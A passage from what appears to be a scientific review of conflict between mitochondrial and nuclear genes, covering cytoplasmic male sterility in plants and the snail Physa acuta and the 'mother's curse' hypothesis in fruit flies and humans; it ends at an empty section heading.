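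If the sterility gene has also spread to every plant, the conflict is hidden. Aalto and colleagues doubt that hidden pairs of sterility genes and restorers usually last, because the sterility gene has lost its advantage and, if restoration still reduces fitness, selection favours mutations that break the pair down. So they don't expect crosses between long-separated hermaphrodite populations to uncover many working pairs. The frequency of hybrid sterility probably underestimates how often such conflicts occurred in the past.

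### Old sterility genes or new ones

The four-step cycle can keep the same sterility gene in a population indefinitely. In the arms-race account, females persist because new sterility genes keep replacing those that restorers have suppressed.

Chance and migration can have a similar effect. In Frank's simulations, the frequency of females depended on genetic variants continually being lost and later returning. A local population may lose a restorer by chance and regain it from its neighbours many generations later, and females can increase in the meantime. Laugier cites a 1998 model by Couvet, Ronce and Gliddon in which two sterility genes and their restorers persisted even though restoration carried no fitness penalty. This required limited gene flow between local populations and occasional local extinctions. Fitness penalties are therefore necessary for coexistence in a single large population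 but not in every network of small ones.

The two explanations predict different patterns in mtDNA. If selection favours whichever type is rare, several mtDNA lineages can coexist for a long time and accumulate differences. If new sterility genes repeatedly replace old ones, each replacement should remove most of the existing variation, because the mtDNA that carries the new gene spreads with it.

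In *Silene*, the evidence favours long coexistence. The 2026 review reports that mitochondrial genes are more diverse in species with females than in species without them. Paternal leakage might also help maintain this diversity, but nobody knows whether it is more frequent in the species with females. Wild beets show a similar pattern. *Mitochondrial phylogeny and distribution of cytoplasmic male sterility-associated genes in Beta vulgaris* (2024) describes groups of related mtDNAs found on both Atlantic and Mediterranean coasts. The spread of beets from separate ice-age refuges doesn't fully explain this, so selection may have preserved old variation.

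Ribwort plantain, *Plantago lanceolata*, doesn't quite fit the simple cycle, because researchers have found no normal mtDNA in it. The species has several sterility genes instead, and a plant makes pollen only if it has a restorer that matches its mtDNA. The sterility genes compete with one another. When restorers for one become common, plants with another are more often female and make more seeds. Thyme, sea beet and bladder campion (*Silene vulgaris*) also have several sterility genes.

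Sex ratios are less informative. Populations of bladder campion range from 30% to 100% hermaphrodites, according to *Scale dependence of sex ratio in wild plant populations*. The populations could be at different points in a cycle, or each could have been founded by a few seeds that happened to carry different genes. A single count also can't show whether the sterility gene is rare in a population or common but mostly suppressed.

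Direct evidence that restorers and sterility genes have harmful side effects in wild plants is limited. Laugier lists studies that link restorers to poorer pollen in sea beet and great blue lobelia and to poorer seeds in ribwort plantain and a species of *Phacelia*, but most covered only one or two populations. Researchers have also reported that sterility genes reduce seed production in ribwort plantain and bladder campion, but they lacked genetic markers to reliably distinguish restored plants from those with normal mtDNA.

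Some evidence also suggests that sterility genes do little harm to restored plants. In sea beet, between 42.5% and 100% of the plants with a sterility gene are restored, yet the share of plants with such a gene ranges from 0 to 89%. Wild radishes are similar. If restored plants did much worse than plants with normal mtDNA, sterility genes should be rare wherever restorers are common.

The plant data support long coexistence better than repeated replacement by new genes, at least in *Silene* and beets. They don't show that the frequencies cycle, because no one has followed a plant population long enough.

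### Male sterility in a snail

Until 2022, biologists knew of CMS only in plants, even though about a third of animal species outside the insects are hermaphrodites and might carry similar genes. New sterility genes probably arise less often in animals, because animal mtDNA is compact and seldom rearranges. Sterile animals are also easy to overlook, because the organs that make sperm are inside the body.

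David and colleagues (2022), in *Extreme mitochondrial DNA divergence underlies genetic conflict over sex determination*, found the first animal case in *Physa acuta*, a freshwater snail about a centimetre long. Each snail normally makes both eggs and sperm. When two mate, one acts as the male and the other as the female. In a population near Lyon, some snails had a type of mtDNA called D, which is very different from the usual type, N. These snails spent less time in the male role, made little or no sperm and hardly ever fathered offspring.

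D differs from N as much as the mtDNAs of snail groups that separated 475 million years ago, but it need not be that old. DNA changes that alter proteins and changes that don't have both accumulated unusually fast in its lineage, so D probably mutates faster than normal mtDNA. Some groups of plants in which females are common also have fast-changing mtDNA. David and colleagues suggest that an arms race with nuclear genes could explain both cases. Alternatively, unstable mtDNA may produce more sterility genes.

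It isn't clear whether the sterile snails have a female advantage. Laugier reports no difference in egg production between D and N snails, but a project report from ANR, the French national research agency, describes higher female fertility in snails that lose their male function. The first step of the cycle depends on this advantage, which may appear only under some conditions.

### A second type of mtDNA and its restorers

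When Laugier and co-workers tested more snails around Lyon, they found another unusual mtDNA, called K, in 12% of the snails at one site and 32% at another. K did not descend from D. In the gene most often used to compare animal species, K differs from N by about 23% and from D by about 28%. Of the 27 wild K snails tested, 22 could father offspring, which suggested that either K was harmless or restorers were suppressing it.

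To find out which, Laugier replaced the snails' nuclear genes. She used 12 maternal lines with K and 13 with N. For 17 generations, mothers from each line mated with albino snails from a laboratory stock that had lived without K for more than 80 generations. The mothers passed on their mtDNA unchanged, while genes from the albino stock replaced about half of the remaining wild nuclear genes in each generation.

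The albino snails also made male fertility easy to test, because albinism is recessive. If an albino mother has pigmented offspring, their father must have been pigmented. In the first generation, K snails fathered about as many young as N snails. In the fifth, 18 of 26 albino partners of K snails had no pigmented offspring, compared with 1 of 26 partners of N snails. After the eleventh generation, about 60% of K snails were sterile, while sterility stayed rare in the N lines. K can therefore cause sterility, and nuclear genes in the wild snails had been suppressing it.

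If a single dominant restorer were responsible, its frequency would have been about 56% in the wild K snails and 26% in the albino stock. The second figure is surprising, because a restorer that lowers fitness should have become very rare after 80 generations without K. Either the restorer has little effect on fitness, or K leaves some snails fertile even without a restorer.

Skarlou, Laugier and colleagues (2025), in *Complex genetic determinism of male-fertility restoration in the gynodioecious snail Physa acuta*, provide evidence for the second possibility. They found that male fertility in snails with CMS was heritable both in a stock with no recent contact with CMS and in a population where CMS was present and mostly restored. The isolated stock seems to have had variants that each slightly change the chance of sterility, and the population that had evolved with CMS to have had strong,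 dominant restorers.

Skarlou and colleagues suggest that the weak variants were present by chance and that strong restorers evolved where CMS gave them an advantage. If so, the view that plant restorers arise before the genes they suppress and the view that they arise afterwards could both be partly right. Existing variation could provide a small effect at first, and selection could later favour a larger one.

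The worldwide distribution of K looks more like recent replacement than long coexistence. K sequences from Lyon, Singapore and South Africa are nearly identical, even though K seems to mutate quickly. Those from Idaho differ from the Lyon sequences by about 7%. Laugier concludes that one version of K recently spread through many populations. But the snail came from North America and has only recently spread around the world with human help, so a few K snails carried abroad could have produced the same pattern. The comparison also uses few sequences.

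### Respiration in sterile and restored snails

Sterility might result from a fault in respiration, as Warmke and Lee proposed for maize. Bererd, Roussel and colleagues compared respiration in D, K and N snails in *Cytoplasmic male sterility and mitochondrial metabolism* (2026). In sterile D snails, complex I contributed less than usual. Complex II, whose proteins all come from nuclear genes, partly made up for this.

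In restored K snails, complex I worked normally. But more protons leaked back across the inner mitochondrial membrane, which wastes energy, and the snails relied more on energy production without oxygen. Bererd and colleagues suggest that this waste explains why K snails grow more slowly. If so, restorers bring back sperm production without removing all the effects of K.

It is unknown how a change in complex I would stop sperm production. D differs from N throughout its length, so it may weaken complex I and cause male sterility separately. Temperature doesn't seem to affect the sterility. In *Temperature-dependant benefits and costs of cytoplasmic male sterility in snail Physa acuta* (2024), male sterility depended on the type of mtDNA and the presence of restorers, but did not differ between the two temperatures tested.

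### Eleven generations of selection

Cameron points out in *The War Within* that a generation of these snails takes about two months, so researchers can observe selection directly. *Cytoplasmic Male Sterility Declines in the Presence of Resistant Nuclear Backgrounds* (Laugier, Béthune and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of the third step of the cycle, in which CMS declines because restorers are common.

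To compare K and N snails fairly, the researchers needed both groups to have the same nuclear genes on average. Laugier describes how they paired 88 K snails with 88 N snails, all from stocks in which restorers were common, and collected eggs from both partners. Each pair's young had the same two parents and differed only in which parent had supplied the egg, and with it the mtDNA. The researchers used these young to found populations with 5, 25, 50 or 75% K snails. They kept 150 adults per generation and tested the mtDNA of about 50 of them in most generations.

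K declined in 13 of the 16 populations that Laugier and colleagues analysed, and fell to zero in the samples from 7. They estimate that K had a fitness disadvantage of about 20%. An earlier version of the analysis, in the thesis, gave an estimate of 18%, with a 95% confidence interval from 9 to 27%.

If K snails have a 20% disadvantage, the ratio of K to N snails is multiplied by 0.8 each generation. In a population that starts with 50% K, the ratio falls from 1 to 0.8^11, or 0.086, after 11 generations, which leaves about 8% K. A population that starts with 75% K falls to about 20% over the same period. The four analysed populations that started at 75% ended with 29, 29, 9 and 0% K, so the estimate is close to their average but not to the result of any single population.

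Much of the variation was due to chance. The frequencies fluctuated as if only about 22 snails, rather than 150, had contributed equally to each generation. But chance doesn't easily explain why K rose from 50% to 98% between the sixth and seventh generations in one population that had started at 50% K. With 22 equal contributors, random changes per generation would have a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points (√(0.5 × 0.5 / 22)), and this jump was more than four times as large. Perhaps very few mothers produced the young in that generation. Leaving out this population raises the thesis estimate only from 18 to 21%, so the conclusion doesn't depend on it.

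Most K snails were still fertile as males, so sterility did not cause their decline. In the sixth generation, 84% of the K snails tested were fertile, compared with 89% of the N snails, and the difference was not statistically significant. Occasional failures are normal in these tests, even for N snails. Restorers were therefore still common, as the experiment required.

The researchers could explain only part of K's disadvantage. In a separate test with 81 pairs, 83.2% of eggs from K mothers survived to become live juveniles, compared with 87.6% from N mothers, a relative reduction of about 5%. If this were K's only disadvantage, K would have fallen from 50% to about 36% in 11 generations, not to 8%. K and N snails had similar body weights and laid similar numbers of eggs.

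Laugier and colleagues suggest that competition increases the disadvantage or affects a trait they didn't measure. The snails in the egg tests had grown up alone, while those in the evolving populations shared a small tank. The researchers collected eggs from each tank for ten days, so snails that matured late could have contributed little to the next generation. The slower growth and wasted energy that Bererd and colleagues report would fit this explanation, but testing it would require an experiment that varies crowding.

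The 20% estimate also combines several possible effects. K might harm restored snails through whatever causes sterility, through its interaction with the restorers, or through other mutations in its very different mtDNA. The N snails also had restorers, and if those reduced the N snails' fitness, the harm associated with K must have been greater than 20%. But only the total disadvantage matters for the third step of the cycle.

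A second experiment in the thesis tested the fourth step, in which restorers decline when there is little CMS to suppress. Laugier and co-workers kept four populations of only K snails and four of only N snails for 11 generations, all starting with the same mix of nuclear genes. They then tested how well each population's nuclear genes restored male fertility in K snails. This ability had declined significantly in the N populations but not in the K populations, which implies that restorers reduce fitness where CMS is absent. The result is easier to reconcile with the 26% estimate for the albino stock if some K snails there are kept fertile by weak variants rather than by a restorer that reduces fitness.

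The snail experiments therefore cover only the half of the cycle in which CMS and restorers decline. They began with restorers already common, so they couldn't show a rare sterility gene spreading or restorers spreading in response. The closest parallel to the spread of restorers comes from a butterfly, *Hypolimnas bolina*, in which bacteria that pass from mother to offspring kill the sons. In Samoa, the spread of a nuclear gene that protects the sons took the population from 99% female to half female in about ten generations.

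## Mother's curse: mitochondrial mutations that harm males

Mitochondrial mutations that harm males can become common even in species with separate sexes, where females make no sperm or pollen and so can't have more offspring by ceasing to make it. This happens because males don't pass on their mtDNA. Biologists call the build-up of such mutations mother's curse, but they disagree about how much harm it does in real animals.

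### Selection through females only

Cosmides and Tooby (1981) made an early version of the argument in *Cytoplasmic Inheritance and Intragenomic Conflict*. They divided the genome into sets of genes that spread under the same conditions, with maternally inherited genes in one set and ordinary nuclear genes in another. They argued that if relatives don't mate with each other, nothing selects for maternally inherited genes that work properly in males. Selection does act on the males' nuclear genes, favouring any that counteract the resulting harm.

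Harming males can even benefit a maternally inherited gene. A son uses food and care that could have gone to his sisters, who have the same mtDNA and can pass it on. A mitochondrial gene that killed sons could therefore spread if more daughters survived as a result. Cosmides and Tooby expected such deaths to come early, because the more a mother invests in a son, the more strongly selection favors nuclear genes in her that prevent his death.

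Frank and Hurst (1996), in *Mitochondria and male disease*, calculated how common a male-harming mutation should become. Suppose the mutation arises in a fraction *μ* of the mtDNA that females pass on, and reduces a female carrier's number of offspring by a fraction *s*. If a share *q* of females carry it, selection removes about *sq* in each generation and mutation adds about *μ*. The two balance when *q* = *μ*/*s*, however much the mutation harms males.

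In their example, the mutation arises in one in 10,000 transmissions, halves male fertility and reduces female fertility by 1%. It settles at a frequency of 1%. If sons and daughters passed it on equally, the average reduction in fertility would be 25.5% and the same formula would give a frequency of about 0.04%, so maternal inheritance makes the mutation some 25 times as common.

Frank and Hurst thought sperm were especially vulnerable to these mutations. Many tissues work reasonably well after their mitochondria have lost 80 or 90% of their capacity. But a sperm uses almost all the energy from its mitochondria to swim, so even a moderate loss should slow it down.

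They regarded the logic as beyond dispute, but left open how often mutations arise that harm males much more than females. Respiration works much the same way in both sexes, so a mutation that disrupts it in males will usually disrupt it in females too. Selection against the mutation in females then also protects males.

Gemmell, Metcalf and Allendorf named the idea in a 2004 paper that also considered the survival of populations. A few infertile males may make little difference to a population if other males can fertilise the eggs. But a mutation that spreads to every male could reduce the number of offspring the population produces.

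### Harm with and without a benefit to females

*Mother's Curse effects on lifespan and aging* (Edmands, 2024), a review of the evidence, distinguishes a weak and a strong form of the hypothesis. In both forms a mitochondrial mutation harms males, but it has little or no effect on females in the weak form and benefits them in the strong form.

If a mitochondrial mutation has no effect on females, chance alone determines whether it spreads. In a population with *N* breeding females, a single new copy has a 1 in *N* chance of eventually replacing all other versions. If such mutations arise at a rate of *μ* per female per generation, about *Nμ* new copies appear each generation, and on average *μ* of them eventually take over, whatever the size of the population. The process is slow, but selection does not prevent it, even if the mutation makes males sterile.

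A mutation that benefits females spreads by selection instead. Suppose 1% of the population carries a variant that increases a female's number of offspring by 1% and halves a male's.

If the variant is mitochondrial, only its effect on females influences its spread. The ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows by 1% per generation, and carriers become the majority after about 460 generations (ln 99 / ln 1.01). If the variant is nuclear and its carriers have one copy, half of those carriers are male on average. While the variant is rare, its frequency is multiplied by (1.01 + 0.5)/2, or 0.755, each generation, so it falls from 1% to about 0.06% in ten generations.

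| Effect on females | Effect on males | Fate of a mitochondrial variant | Does selection on the two genomes oppose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1% | −50% | Stays rare, at about *μ*/0.01 | No, both select against it |
| None | −50% | Drifts by chance | No, only nuclear genes are under selection |
| +1% | −50% | Spreads, unless chance eliminates it early | Yes |

Only the strong form therefore counts as mitonuclear conflict. In the weak form, a nuclear gene can repair the damage to males without reducing the transmission of the mtDNA, so selection never favours a mitochondrial mutation that undoes the repair. In the strong form, a repair that also removes the benefit to females does reduce that transmission, and an arms race can follow.

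Cytoplasmic male sterility is the extreme case of the strong form. In species with separate sexes, females must benefit in some way other than by saving resources on pollen. The mutation may kill sons, leaving more resources for their sisters, or it may work better in females than in males.

### Fruit flies with exchanged mitochondria

Researchers can look for the curse by placing different mtDNAs in flies with the same nuclear genome, usually by repeated backcrossing. If mtDNA has accumulated mutations that harm mainly males, measurements should vary more from one mtDNA to another in males than in females. The strong form also predicts that mtDNAs that are good for one sex tend to be bad for the other.

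The first conclusive support for mother's curse came from an experiment that Innocenti, Morrow and Dowling published in 2011, according to *Mother's curse is pervasive across a large mitonuclear Drosophila panel* (Carnegie, Reuter and colleagues, 2021). The experiment combined each of five mtDNAs with the same nuclear genome and measured the activity of nuclear genes in both sexes. In males, changing the mtDNA altered the activity of about 10% of the genes, most of them active in the testes and other parts of the male reproductive system. It had no major effect in female tissues.

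This difference is striking, but as Edmands points out, a change in gene activity may not change the amount of protein, let alone fitness. In 2016, Mossman and colleagues did not find the same male bias, though they used fewer mtDNAs and took some from another fly species.

A fly mutation in *CYTB*, the mitochondrial gene for a part of complex III, has a more direct effect. Clancy and colleagues linked this single mutation to male sterility in 2011. It looked harmful only to males until 2015, when Camus, Wolf and colleagues reported that the mtDNA carrying it has opposing effects on fertility and ageing, both within each sex and between the sexes. The mutation may therefore be closer to the strong form than to the weak one, but a benefit to females in one trait doesn't establish that they leave more offspring overall.

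In 2018, Camus and Dowling looked for that kind of trade-off by comparing reproductive success across mtDNAs. They found a negative correlation between male and female success, as the strong form predicts. Edmands counts this among the best evidence for the strong form in animals, but considers the evidence for such opposing effects limited.

The results of all these experiments could reflect a peculiarity of the nuclear genome that the researchers used. Carnegie and colleagues therefore combined nine mtDNAs with nine nuclear genomes, from fly strains collected on five continents. One of the 81 combinations did not survive. The team measured the wings of 15 males and 15 females from each of the other 80. Wing size is a good guide to body size, and growth depends heavily on mitochondria.

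With eight of the nine nuclear genomes, wing size varied more among mtDNAs in males than in females. If the sexes were equally variable, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 4% of the time (20/512). The exception was a nuclear genome whose flies were unusually sickly.

The effect was small, with mtDNA alone accounting for 2.3% of the variation in wing size in males and 0.9% in females. Particular combinations of mtDNA and nuclear genome accounted for 15.6% in males and 10.8% in females. The nuclear genome alone accounted for about half in both sexes.

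The 4% calculation also treats the nine nuclear genomes as independent tests, although all nine were paired with the same mtDNAs. One mtDNA with an unusual effect on males could influence several of the comparisons. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because the effect of an mtDNA depended so much on the nuclear genome, but the result is less secure than if it had come from nine separate experiments.

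Carnegie and colleagues found no sign of the strong form. Combinations that made males larger generally made females larger too, with a correlation of 0.83. Nuclear genes could account for most of that correlation, but the correlations within each nuclear genome were also positive. Larger wings also may not mean higher fitness in males. The experiment therefore shows that mtDNA affects male growth more than female growth, but it doesn't show that mtDNA has accumulated mutations that reduce male reproduction.

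### A mutation that damages only sperm

*A mitochondrial DNA hypomorph of cytochrome oxidase specifically impairs male fertility* (Patel, Miriyala and colleagues, 2016) describes a search for a mutation that harms only males. The researchers tried to stop selection on male flies in 12 experimental lines for 35 generations. In each generation, they mated 300 virgin females with 100 males from the original stock instead of with their brothers, so a mitochondrial mutation that made the brothers sterile would have no effect on the line. The constant supply of outside males also left little opportunity for nuclear suppressors to evolve. In six other lines, females mated with males from their own line.

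At the end of the experiment, males from one line had significantly fewer offspring than males from the other lines, but the fertility of its females had not changed. In that line, 98% of the DNA sequences had a mutation that changed one amino acid in COX2, a subunit of complex IV.

However, the mutation was already present in 59% of the sequences from the original stock, so the experiment had not produced it. It had nearly taken over in only one of the 12 lines. Chance alone could explain that rise, and Patel and colleagues acknowledge that they can't attribute it to their breeding scheme.

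The mutation is still informative, because the researchers could study it separately from other changes in the mtDNA. They used the original stock to breed flies with only mutant mtDNA and flies with only normal mtDNA. At 25°C, males with the mutation lost fertility as they aged. At 29°C, they were almost sterile even when young. Fly sperm develop in groups of 64 and normally separate before maturing, but the mutant sperm formed tangled clumps, and those that matured swam poorly.

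Complex IV was about 20% less active at 29°C in both sexes, but Patel and colleagues found no effect on female fertility, or on lifespan, heat tolerance or a test of nerve function in either sex. This fits Frank and Hurst's suggestion that sperm are more sensitive than other cells to a moderate loss of mitochondrial function. The explanation can't simply be a general energy shortage, because males with the mutation had normal ATP levels, though the researchers couldn't measure ATP in the testes alone.

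This is probably the clearest animal example of the weak form. But the fertility tests used ten groups of flies for each type of mtDNA, too few to detect a 1% difference between females. Even a difference that small would determine whether the mutation spreads or stays rare.

Nuclear genes often prevented the damage. Patel and colleagues crossed females carrying the mutation with males from other strains and tested the sons at 29°C. Most crosses produced sons with partly or fully restored fertility, including at least five of the six crosses with strains from a single wild population. In the restored males the researchers checked, complex IV was as active with mutant mtDNA as with normal mtDNA.

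The researchers searched the genomes of 290 other strains and did not find the mutation, so these suppressors are not clear evidence of an arms race. Suppressors are common even though the mutation appears to be rare, much like restorers in thale cress. They may have evolved for another reason, or the mutation may once have been more widespread. Alternatively, the laboratory stock may have unusually sensitive nuclear genes, so that what looks like a suppressor in other flies is the normal version.

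### Leber's optic neuropathy in Quebec

The best human evidence comes from Leber's hereditary optic neuropathy, a disease that destroys the nerve cells connecting the eye to the brain. Three mtDNA mutations that affect complex I cause about 90% of cases. According to *Mitochondrial Diseases*, a 2025 review, fewer than half of male carriers and fewer than 10% of female carriers develop symptoms.

To show mother's curse, a study must find that male carriers leave fewer descendants and that the mutation persists anyway. A higher rate of disease in men than in women is not enough. Most patients lose their sight as young adults, and some may still have as many children as anyone else.

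In *Mother's curse neutralizes natural selection against a human genetic disease*, Milot, Moreau and colleagues (2017) tested this in the French-Canadian population, which has exceptionally complete family records. Earlier research had traced one of the three mutations, T14484C, to a Frenchwoman who sailed to the colony in 1669 as one of several hundred women sent there to marry. The researchers used genealogies to infer who had inherited her mtDNA, identifying 2,038 carriers and following the mutation for 290 years (Milot, *The mother's curse, from flies to humans*).

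Male carriers had much lower fitness than female carriers or men without the mutation. If fathers had passed on mtDNA instead of mothers, the mutation would have declined by 35.5% per generation, falling to little more than 1% of its starting frequency in about ten generations. Based on the reproduction of female carriers, the researchers instead predicted a slight increase, which was not statistically significant.

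The male disadvantage came mostly from deaths in infancy, not from blindness or low fertility in adults. Milot notes that the medical literature had not previously linked the mutation to infant deaths, which makes the result important if it is right but is also a reason for caution. All the carriers inherited their mtDNA from one woman, so the comparison can't separate the effect of T14484C from the effects of other variants in that mtDNA.

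Milot and colleagues suggest that female carriers may have had an advantage, which would make this a case of the strong form. One possible reason, based on Cosmides and Tooby's argument, is that a mother who loses a son in infancy may have another child sooner. But the increase is too uncertain to show that females benefited. The study is much stronger evidence that selection failed to remove a mutation that harmed males.

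Researchers have proposed physiological explanations for why men suffer more from the disease. *Mitochondria in Retinal Ganglion Cells* describes experiments in which oestrogen caused cells to make more mitochondria, which might protect women. Genes on the X chromosome may also contribute, though Frank and Hurst cite several studies that found no evidence for this. These explanations are compatible with mother's curse, which explains why the mutation persists despite the harm to men.

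Evidence on human fertility is weaker. A 2000 study found that sperm swam less well in men with one group of related mtDNAs. Later studies, including a 2012 study of British men by Mossman and colleagues, found no effect of mtDNA on sperm movement.

The question matters for mitochondrial replacement, a treatment that gives an embryo a donor's mtDNA so that it doesn't inherit a mitochondrial disease. An advisory panel in the United States recommended starting with only male embryos, since men would not pass on the donor's mtDNA. Edmands warns that this may be riskier for the children themselves. If the donor's mtDNA contains mutations that her family's nuclear genes suppress, boys who inherit different nuclear genes may suffer more than girls would.

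### Null and reversed results

Edmands describes the evidence for mother's curse as "quite patchy overall". Her examples include 13 fruit-fly studies that support the hypothesis and seven that don't, sometimes on the same traits. Even the same researchers have got conflicting results from related experiments. In 2019, Nagarajan-Radha and colleagues found that mtDNA had larger effects on lifespan in female fruit flies than in males, contrary to the hypothesis. In 2020, they found that it affected metabolic rate as the hypothesis predicts.

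Montooth, Dhawanjewar and Meiklejohn also reported a reversed result in 2019, in flies whose mtDNA and nuclear genes were poorly matched. Edmands lists their experiment among those in which females were affected more. The mismatched males lost fertility only if they had developed at a high temperature, and a different diet partly restored it. If the researchers had tested only males in warm conditions, the flies would have looked like a good example of mother's curse.

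The copepod *Tigriopus californicus*, a small crustacean, is a useful comparison because it has no sex chromosomes. One experiment found effects on gene activity that support the hypothesis. Another, which measured fertility and lifespan, did not support it. In crosses between the two most distantly related populations, mismatched genomes reduced fitness more in females. Gene activity may again be a poor guide to the whole animal, since *Molecular consequences of mitochondrial replacement may be masked from organismal traits*, a 2025 study of the same species, reports that exchanging mtDNA can have molecular effects that don't show up in the animal's traits.

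Broad surveys have not found the expected larger effects in males either. In 2014, Dobler and colleagues combined results from 14 animal species and found that genes inherited through the cytoplasm tended to have larger effects in females. In 2023, Cayuela and colleagues compared 108 mammal species and found that the accumulation of mtDNA mutations was no more closely related to lifespan or ageing in males than in females. Edmands notes that both surveys had limited statistical power. They give reason to doubt a large, general effect, but they could easily have missed a small one.

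The most recent experiments also give mixed results. *Mechanisms Maintaining Mitochondrial DNA Polymorphisms* (2025) measured development time, resistance to drying out and the proportion of males among adults in *Drosophila subobscura*, a fly species in which two types of mtDNA are common. The effects of mtDNA differed between the sexes in only a few comparisons.

In *Mitochondrial genetic effects mediate the response to stress through development*, Chakraborty, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) gave fruit flies mismatched mtDNA and exposed the larvae to poor diets and other metabolic stress. The effects depended on sex and fly line. Female fertility was among the traits that varied strongly with the mtDNA and the treatment, so a mismatch doesn't reliably spare females.

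### Other causes of male harm

Several other factors can make mtDNA appear to harm males in particular, and the most important is sex chromosomes. A male fly or mammal has one X chromosome and a female has two, so a harmful recessive gene on the X affects him even when a normal second copy would protect her. If such a gene made animals sensitive to a certain mtDNA, that mtDNA would harm mainly males in an experiment, even if selection on females had nothing to do with its spread. Among the animals in which Edmands finds support for the mother's curse hypothesis, only the copepod lacks sex chromosomes.

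Carnegie and colleagues tried to rule this out by measuring how much wing size varied among flies with different nuclear genomes, each paired with its original mtDNA. If males were more variable in general, they should have varied more here. They didn't, but with nine strains the comparison can't exclude a small difference. It also doesn't test whether the X changes how a male responds to a new mtDNA.

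Differences in lifespan are even harder to interpret. Women outlive men, and females outlive males in most mammals, which fits mother's curse. But in birds and butterflies, males tend to live longer, although they also inherit their mtDNA from their mothers. Sex chromosomes explain both patterns, because the shorter-lived sex is the one with two different sex chromosomes, which is the male in mammals and the female in birds and butterflies. Competition for mates may also shorten males' lives.

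In experiments that use mtDNA from another species, mitonuclear incompatibility could also affect females and so hide mother's curse. This might explain some of the negative results in flies, but other work on the same flies found that exchanging mtDNA within a species had larger effects than exchanging it between species.

Finally, some studies measured only male fertility, so they can show that an mtDNA harms males but not that it spares females. Edmands counts seven of the supporting studies in this group. The COX2 study is more convincing because it tested both sexes for several traits.

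### What could weaken the curse

Nuclear suppressors may hide many mitochondrial mutations that harm males. To see how quickly a suppressor could spread, suppose a mitochondrial mutation halves male fertility and a rare nuclear gene fully restores it without doing any harm. If a share *x* of males have the mutation, the average male has 1 − 0.5*x* times the normal number of offspring, so a male with the suppressor has 1/(1 − 0.5*x*) times as many as average. An ordinary nuclear gene spends half its time in females, where this suppressor has no benefit, so its frequency multiplies each generation by the average of 1/(1 − 0.5*x*) and 1. A suppressor on the Y chromosome is always in males, so its frequency multiplies by the full 1/(1 − 0.5*x*).

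| Share of males with the mutation | Growth of an ordinary nuclear suppressor | Growth of a suppressor on the Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | × 1.0025 | × 1.005 |
| 50% | × 1.17 | × 1.33 |
| 100% | × 1.5 | × 2 |

As with plant restorers, selection for a nuclear suppressor is weak while the mitochondrial mutation is rare, but strong once it is common. If a suppressor arises, it can spread much faster than a mitochondrial mutation that gives females a 1% advantage. But a suitable nuclear mutation may not arise in time, and theorists disagree about how often suppressors keep pace with harmful mitochondrial mutations. Suppressors on the Y chromosome could even create the opposite problem, a "father's curse", because selection would also favour Y-linked genes that help males even if they harm females.

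Suppression makes the curse hard to measure, because the harm, like hidden male sterility in plants, may appear only after a cross. That may be why so much of the evidence comes from flies, beetles and copepods, which researchers can easily cross in the laboratory. Suppression also makes the hypothesis hard to refute, since males could be healthy either because they have no harmful mutations or because suppressors mask the effects.

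Mating between relatives exposes mtDNA to selection on males. A brother and sister have the same mtDNA, so if they mate, a variant that lowers his fertility also reduces the number of offspring she leaves. The variant that increases a female's offspring by 1% and halves a male's fertility would decline if more than about 2% of females mated only with a brother, assuming his low fertility halves the number of eggs that develop. Carriers would average 1.01 × (1 − 0.5*f*) times as many offspring as other females, where *f* is the fraction of females that mate only with a brother. A variant that harmed males but had no direct effect on females would decline with any amount of such mating, though very slowly if the mating were rare.

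This calculation applies only if the brother's infertility leaves eggs unfertilised. If the mutation makes males worse at competing for mates, a sister who mates with a carrier may lose nothing.

Brothers can also affect their sisters without mating with them, which could either weaken or strengthen the curse. If brothers help their sisters, selection can remove a mutation that harms the brothers. If they compete with their sisters for food, the same harm may give the sisters an advantage. Keaney and colleagues showed in 2020 that both effects are possible in fruit flies.

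Paternal leakage has a similar effect to mating between relatives, because it gives males some chance to pass on their mtDNA. If a fraction *p* of offspring inherited all their mtDNA from the father, the variant in the example would change by a factor of 1.01(1 − *p*) + 0.5*p* per generation, so it would decline once *p* exceeded about 2%. Edmands cites estimates that up to 6% of fruit flies inherit some paternal mtDNA. But these flies usually inherit their mother's mtDNA too, so *p* is effectively much lower. Leakage evidently doesn't eliminate the problem, since most of the evidence for the curse also comes from fruit flies.

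It also matters which offspring inherit the father's mtDNA. Parakatselaki, Zapri and colleagues (2026), in *Paternal leakage of mitochondrial DNA is genetically controlled in Drosophila*, crossed two fly species and found that leakage was strongly heritable and much more common in sons than in daughters. Crosses between species may disturb the usual exclusion of paternal mtDNA, so the pattern may differ within a species. If the same pattern holds within a species, much of the leaked mtDNA ends up in males and is lost when they die, unless it leaks again to their offspring.

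## Why conflict survives close integration

The conflicts over pollen, sperm and sons could be left over from the merger that produced mitochondria, or new ones could keep arising. Havird and colleagues think opposed selection was probably much more important early on, when mitochondria had larger genomes and depended less on the nucleus. As the nucleus took over most mitochondrial functions, many sources of conflict disappeared.

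Most of the conflicts that biologists can study today are much younger than the merger. Sterility genes such as *WA352* in rice formed from pieces of other genes long afterward, and a conflict over pollen can't be older than pollen, which is only a few hundred million years old. But these conflicts arise because mitochondria have had their own genome since the merger, and that genome keeps mutating.

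Old conflicts can end without a trace, so the youth of the known sterility genes doesn't show that conflict has always been equally common. *No evidence for strong cytonuclear conflict over sex allocation* (Vellnow, Vizoso and colleagues, 2017) describes several possible endings. A restorer may spread to every individual, after which the sterility gene disappears. If the restorer lowers fitness, it may then disappear too. Or, before any restorer arises, a sterility gene may take over a population of hermaphrodites that can't fertilise themselves, and the population dies out. Biologists are therefore most likely to find conflicts that are recent or have reached a stalemate.

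### Three conditions

Mitochondrial and nuclear genes can conflict over male reproduction only if three conditions hold. The mitochondrial genome must still replicate separately, it must reach the next generation by a different route from the nuclear genome, and its mutations must be able to change how much the organism invests in males or male organs. If any of these conditions fails, this conflict should end or change direction, and there are natural cases in which each one differs.

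| What is different | Where | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| There is no mtDNA | Some single-celled organisms | No mitonuclear conflict |
| mtDNA passes through pollen | Some conifers | Selection on mtDNA favours pollen over seeds |
| Each sex passes on its own mtDNA | Many mussels and clams | Selection on each type favours the sex that passes it on |
| The genome seldom rearranges | Animal mtDNA, plant chloroplasts | Fewer sterility genes |

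Competition among mtDNA copies within a cell is a separate problem that a shared route of inheritance would not end, as the selfish mtDNA of baker's yeast shows.

### Cells without mtDNA

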